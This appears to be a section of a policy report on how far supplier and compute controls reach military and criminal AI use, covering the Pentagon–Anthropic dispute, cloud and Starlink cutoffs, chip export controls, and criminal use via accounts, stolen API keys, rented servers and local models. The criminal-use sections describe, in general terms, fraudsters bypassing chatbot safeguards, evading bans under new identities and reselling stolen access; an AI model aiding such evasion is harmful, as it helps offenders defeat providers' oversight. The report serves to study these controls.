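Large language models that help an army analyze intelligence or plan operations need much more memory than a Jetson has, so they normally run in data centers. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested how much control a supplier keeps over a model once an army has it.

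The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DefenseScoop's *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon’s threat to blacklist Anthropic* reported that, of the four companies, only Anthropic had models in the Pentagon's classified work in February 2026, through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began demanding a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI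 could do with data about Americans.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from military work, or force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defense. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

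#### The fear of a switch

The Pentagon's justification was largely that Anthropic might switch Claude off. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior during combat operations. One of his reasons was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company didn't object to that use.

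Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court, that once the military deploys Claude in a secure system, the company can't access the model, see how the military uses it, or alter or disable it.

The California court found it undisputed that a deployed model doesn't change by itself and that Anthropic can't update it as a company updates ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for operations. The two prohibitions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

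Anthropic has more control over its ordinary commercial service, which has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The version for national security customers has only a monitor that scores requests for risk. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

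#### Two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". It ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on military AI. It also noted that officials were discussing cooperation on a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, which would make little sense if they expected the company to sabotage its products.

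On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defense work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the argument that no kill switch exists. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". They read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing a function, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberate and deceptive subversion, and warned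 that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the government's demands or be branded a threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree. The designation remains in effect for now.

#### What a supplier can withhold

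The majority identifies the only technical power a supplier in Anthropic's position has, which is to withhold the next model or train it to behave differently. The supplier can't switch off the model an army already uses, so an army that loses its supplier can keep that model until a rival offers a better one. The Pentagon had a new agreement within hours, although moving to another model takes much longer. A former defense official told DefenseScoop that Palantir would have to remove Anthropic's technology from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform.

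The dispute also shows how a state may react to limits on its own armed forces. The Pentagon treated two contract clauses, which had no technical means of enforcement, as an attempt to gain a veto over military decisions. It seems very unlikely to accept a chip that stops working when a foreign government, or even an American company, withholds a license. A government that accepts permissive action links on its nuclear weapons also holds the codes, so those links are not a counterexample.

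Judges may also be reluctant to intervene. The appeals court refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

A foreign army is even harder to restrain, because it can run an open-weight model on a few servers at a closed site. Export controls matter if the army wants to give AI to every headquarters, but much less if it wants AI for a single planning cell.

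### Services from a foreign provider

An army that rents computing from a foreign company can lose access if the company suspends its account, as Microsoft did to part of the Israeli military in 2025.

That August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the Israeli defense ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions for one unit within the ministry. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

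Microsoft could easily stop the service, but discovering how it was being used was harder. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's content. Journalists with sources inside the military had found out what the archive was for. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first article, and that sources expected it to go to Amazon's cloud. Losing Microsoft as a supplier inconvenienced the unit, but it apparently kept the archive.

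The 2026 restrictions on Russian use of Starlink had a more immediate effect. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, not an AI system, but it is the closest wartime example of a company shutting down hardware that an army physically holds. Russian troops had acquired terminals through intermediaries, used them for communications at the front and begun mounting them on attack drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a whitelist that limited service in Ukraine to terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities.

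Ukraine's defense ministry said that this blocked the Russian terminals, and Ukrainian officials described serious disruption to Russian communications, though they had an interest in reporting success. They soon warned that Russians were trying to get Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them, which at least suggests that the Russians still wanted the service.

The whitelist avoided the difficulty that Microsoft had faced. SpaceX didn't have to work out which terminals were Russian, because Ukraine told it which ones to leave on. An operating license for chips would work on the same principle. But a Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, so its holder has to ask for service, while most AI chips work on their own. The whitelist also depended on a government that wanted the restriction and could register its own side's equipment. Ukrainian users who failed to register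 lost service too.

Cutting off a drone's connection works only as long as the drone needs one, and an army that has lost a service once is likely to look for equipment that doesn't need it. The recovered Molniya that TechRadar describes had a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, expects navigation, the choice of target and the attack to become fully autonomous. The Starlink restrictions aren't the sole cause, because electronic jamming already gave both sides a reason to build such drones.

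### Weapons research on large computers

Weapons laboratories use supercomputers to simulate explosions, aircraft and missiles, and increasingly to train AI models. Large numbers of advanced chips matter more for this work than for any other military use. According to Gerut, the US chip rules of October 2022 were meant to slow China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and its intelligence collection and surveillance.

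Purchasing records show that Chinese military organizations have bought American chips. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at CSET, identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, in 24 Chinese military contracts from 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, had obtained American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, despite US export restrictions on it since 1997. A year later, Reuters found tenders showing that Chinese military bodies and state universities had bought small batches of Nvidia chips after the 2022 ban.

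Most of these purchases were far too small for a supercomputer or for training a leading model, but they were large enough for experiments, and resellers could supply them without attracting much attention. Public tenders probably also exclude anything the military bought in secret. Prosecutors say that one smuggling scheme sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, but the final user in such cases is often unknown.

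China's military researchers have also sought the means to design their own chips. In July 2025 the American company Cadence Design Systems admitted that its employees had transferred chip design technology to the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. Gerut reports that the US government believes the university builds supercomputers that support simulations of nuclear explosions and other military work. Cadence agreed to a settlement that included $95 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

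#### What the controls have delayed

The same university had built Tianhe-2, which was the world's fastest supercomputer in early 2015. That year the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade because it believed China was using the machine for work on nuclear explosives. The university had to design its own accelerator, and the upgrade came around two years late. But in 2016 China unveiled a faster supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, whose processors were all Chinese designs. The ban didn't keep China from having a leading supercomputer, and it probably gave the country another reason to develop its own chips.

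Delaying a country's access to a faster computer doesn't necessarily delay its weapons. The established nuclear powers designed their first weapons with machines far weaker than a modern phone, and a laboratory that can't run a simulation in a week may be able to run it in a month. Weapons programs are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the Tianhe-2 ban or the later chip rules delayed them. The delay is probably greatest for work that requires many large simulations or training big models, because slower hardware limits how many ideas researchers can try.

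According to Gerut, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026. The largest was a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, twice the value of the equipment the company illegally shipped. Penalties on that scale give large American suppliers a strong reason to check their customers. However, the advanced chips that the United States allows into China could still reach the Chinese military through civilian buyers.

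The table compares the four uses.

| Military use | Does it need hardware that others control? | Can outsiders find it? | Can they stop it? | Is anyone entitled and willing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI aboard weapons | No, cheap modules are on open sale | Usually only after recovering the weapon | No | Exporters can act against sellers, but the army's own government wants the weapon |
| Analysis and planning on an army's own systems | Partly, for use on a large scale | Rarely, at closed sites | A supplier can withhold the next model, not the current one | The state resists limits on itself |
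| Services from a foreign provider | Yes, until the army moves | Sometimes, often with outside help | Yes, quickly | Sometimes, under public or government pressure |
| Weapons research | Yes, though less as Chinese chips improve | Partly, through purchases and trade records | They can block sales, but not chips already delivered | Yes, but trade interests weaken the controls |

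## How far the controls reach criminal use

Criminals can get AI by signing up with a commercial service, by stealing or buying someone else's access to one, by renting servers, or by running an open-weight model on their own machines. A provider can cut off a criminal who signed up for its service within minutes by closing the account, but the police have to find the machine to stop someone who runs a model on their own hardware.

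Most public evidence on criminal use comes from AI companies' reports on users they have banned. A gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers won't appear in these reports unless it also uses a commercial service, so the number of published cases doesn't show how much criminal AI use depends on commercial accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, also presents the most notable and novel activity the company found rather than typical misuse. Anthropic suggested in an August 2025 report that its cases probably reflected behavior across all leading models, which is plausible but hard for one company to check.

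Two other sources draw on wider evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also uses break-ins that Google's Mandiant staff investigated. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), from Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses reports from national police forces.

### Ordinary accounts

Fraud gangs use commercial chatbots much as lawful businesses do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and workers then pressed them to pay for invented tasks. The gang also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports on its victims.

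OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and a customer that was connecting its own software to OpenAI's models. It estimated, mainly from what the scammers had typed, that the operation was defrauding hundreds of people a month. A second group, also probably in Cambodia, posed as law firms and the FBI's internet crime center and offered to recover fraud victims' money. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

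Criminals have used ordinary accounts for extortion and intrusion too. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) covers a July 2025 campaign against at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The attackers stole data and threatened to publish it, with some ransom demands above $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built an automated screening tool to catch similar activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes bans on accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups developing malware. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and that 67.3 percent of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

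A provider controls the hardware behind these accounts and has the right to close them, but recognizing the crime is difficult. Anthropic found that a China-based company had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on a network of dating apps where users were told that everyone was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges.

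#### What happened after the bans

The reports rarely track fraudsters after a ban, so the evidence on whether offenders return comes mostly from other kinds of user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that had been secretly reselling Claude to life scientists in countries the company doesn't serve. The operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new names. Fraud gangs have at least as much reason as these users to try to regain access.

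An offender can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI increasingly finds that the people it bans were using several models. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI found signs that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The reports also mentioned AI models running on local machines.

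### Stolen and resold access

Programs usually connect to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Someone who steals a key can run a model under the owner's name. According to Business Standard, the owner may have to pay for every request.

Several of Anthropic's 2026 cases involved stolen AI keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took keys from the companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A Russian-speaking gang that had previously extorted hotel booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly in the hope of reaching an unreleased version of Claude,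 which it failed to do. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

Criminals who don't steal keys can buy them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found that many sellers advertise stolen logins openly, and the security company Sysdig describes a marketplace that took PayPal and cryptocurrency. Buyers can't always trust what they get. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to another model under the name "Claude" and stole its customers' logins.

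Even some criminal services that claim to be independent depend on large providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as "self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Security Affairs' *Google* explains that most offenders rely on established services because they can't build their own models. Europol, citing industry intelligence, says fraudsters often use public chatbots whose safeguards they have bypassed. These findings are the best evidence that controls at the data center reach a good deal of crime. But offenders who can't build a model can still download one, so they may rely on these services more for convenience than out of need.

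A provider can cancel a stolen key, and the owner will usually want it to. Detecting the theft takes longer, because the real owner passed the know-your-customer check. Location checks and chip licenses don't help either, because the lawful operator is running a licensed chip in the right building.

Anthropic can now require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. That makes access more expensive for a reseller, but criminals also trade in identities. Europol describes a Latvian group, arrested in October 2025, that used 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards to rent out phone numbers for fraud and other crimes. The numbers were registered to people from over 80 countries, and customers used them to open more than 49 million online accounts. Europol doesn't say whether any of those accounts were with AI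 companies, but such a service would make a check that relies on a phone number less reliable.

### Rented servers

A gang that rents a server with AI chips can load its own copy of an open-weight model. The host normally can't see what the model writes but can still switch off the machine.

Public reports describe many cases of criminals renting ordinary servers but very few of them renting AI chips. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to search phone apps for passwords and keys, but the AI model they used ran on Anthropic's service. The clearest case of rented AI hardware in Anthropic's report involves a freelance team in Russia, not a criminal gang, which rented a machine with a graphics processor to train software for attack drones. The small number of cases involving rented AI chips may partly reflect who writes the reports, since most come from companies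 that sell access to their own models.

A mainstream cloud company will usually switch off a rented server if the police ask, but criminals prefer what Europol calls bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints and court orders. Many criminals also rent through a chain of subtenants in different countries. The police may then spend months sending requests to one intermediary after another and still receive incomplete records.

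Police do sometimes seize the servers criminals use. In November 2025, Swiss and German authorities seized three servers in Switzerland belonging to Cryptomixer, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency. It had been running since 2016 and had processed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin. Europol reports that some gangs have stopped renting servers and bought their own, which lets them avoid identity checks and makes the servers harder to locate and seize.

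### Small models on criminals' own machines

A gang with its own computer can use an open-weight model without an account, but the models that fit on one gaming graphics card lag behind the best closed ones. How far the controls limit a crime therefore depends largely on how good a model it requires.

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated how much computing power several kinds of misuse would take. He started from real cases, including a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit and an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. He divided each campaign into the text, images or audio that an AI model would have to produce, and measured the work for each on an Nvidia V100, an older data center chip. All the models had fewer than 30 billion weights. He also ran simulations that varied uncertain details, such as the length of a message or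 the resolution of an image.

Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100 GPUs would be enough for all of them, even at the highest estimates, and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

Puri next asked whether governments could solve the problem by lowering their compute limits. He measured the computation used for five lawful purposes: recognizing objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. The computation used in a single academic protein experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt a great deal of research and business.

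The study's main weakness is that it measures the cost of producing the material, not whether the material would fool anyone. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but he cites experiments in which a 7-billion-weight model was more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and in which people recognized fake faces and voices only about 60 percent of the time. Fraud also depends on much more than text quality. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising, which a better model wouldn't have supplied, was an important reason the Indonesian romance scam worked.

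Governments could in theory require chips to include a mechanism that detects misuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges one attraction of this idea, that developers of open-weight models would no longer be expected to monitor their users, which they can't do. But it argues that such a mechanism would be a legally required security weakness and, at worst, would let the government watch all the work done on those chips. To catch a fraudster who uses a gaming card, the mechanism would also have to be in everyone else's gaming cards.

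### What phone locks suggest about stolen chips

A remote lock might still discourage people from stealing AI hardware. The best-known precedent is Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013, which stops anyone from setting up a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. Over the following 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by half in London, by two-fifths in San Francisco and by a quarter in New York, according to MacRumors (2015).

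These figures compare one year with the year before, so they don't separate the lock's effect from that of other changes, such as different policing. The lock was also optional for most of that time, since Apple didn't turn it on by default until the fall of 2014. But WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung phones, which had no such lock, rose while thefts of Apple products fell. This makes it more likely that the lock had an effect, and suggests that some thieves switched to other phones. Not all of them did, because mobile phone robberies overall fell by 16 percent in New York.

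National surveys also suggest that phone thefts fell. Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) estimated that thieves took 3.1 million phones from Americans in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, a fall of about a third. But the two surveys used slightly different methods, which could explain some of the difference, according to Fox News' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows*.

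The result for phone locks probably also applies to thieves who steal AI servers to resell them. A server that won't run without its owner's permission is worth much less, and a data center would report the theft quickly. But a truckload of servers can be worth millions of dollars, so a buyer could afford far more expert help in removing the lock than a street thief could. Thieves could also turn to chips without locks, and at present no chips have them. Phone locks work because the victim wants the phone disabled, but a front company that hands its chips to a smuggler doesn't want them disabled.

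The precedent is less relevant to criminal use of AI because, in the published cases, offenders who wanted computing power stole keys and logins rather than chips.

### Whether large operations need rented capacity

Supporters of compute controls can reply that a gang is limited in what it can do with small models on private machines. To work on a large scale, they argue, it has to rent computing capacity, which leaves payment and identity records that investigators can follow.

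Text-based fraud may not need enough hardware for the controls to reach it. The dating-app company sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, or roughly two a second. At 50 tokens each, that is about 100 tokens a second, which two gaming cards could produce if each generated 50 tokens a second. The real requirement would be higher, because the model also has to process each conversation before answering and messages don't arrive evenly through the day. But even 20 cards would fit in one room. Puri adds that damage doesn't always grow with scale. The Brexit network produced only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

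The reply is stronger for intrusions. In several of Anthropic's cases, groups of AI agents worked on many victims at once for hours or days. Such work benefits from the best models, and open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in most other fields. A gang running the largest open models for many agents would need servers rather than gaming cards. Without commercial services, it would probably have to accept worse results or spend much more.

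The records help only if they lead to the right person. A stolen key leads to its owner rather than the thief, and a reseller's account may lead to a false name and a stolen credit card. But criminals make mistakes, and providers' records have exposed some of them. Anthropic could see the aliases and server addresses of one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, and it passed information about the group to the authorities. Records of rented capacity are therefore useful to investigators after a crime, even where a check at sign-up would not have prevented it.

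The table compares the four routes.

| How criminals get AI | Does it need hardware that others control? | Can outsiders find it? | Can they stop it? | Is anyone entitled and willing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Yes, until the user switches to a local model | Often, from the requests | Yes, but the user may return under another name | Yes, the provider |
| Stolen or resold access | Yes | Usually later, because it looks like the owner's use | Yes, until the thief gets another key | Yes, the provider and usually the victim |
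| Rented server | Yes | Sometimes, through payment and rental records | Yes, if they can reach the actual host | Mainstream hosts usually, bulletproof hosts no |
| Own machine | No | Only through ordinary police work | Only by seizing the machine | Police, if the local government cooperates |
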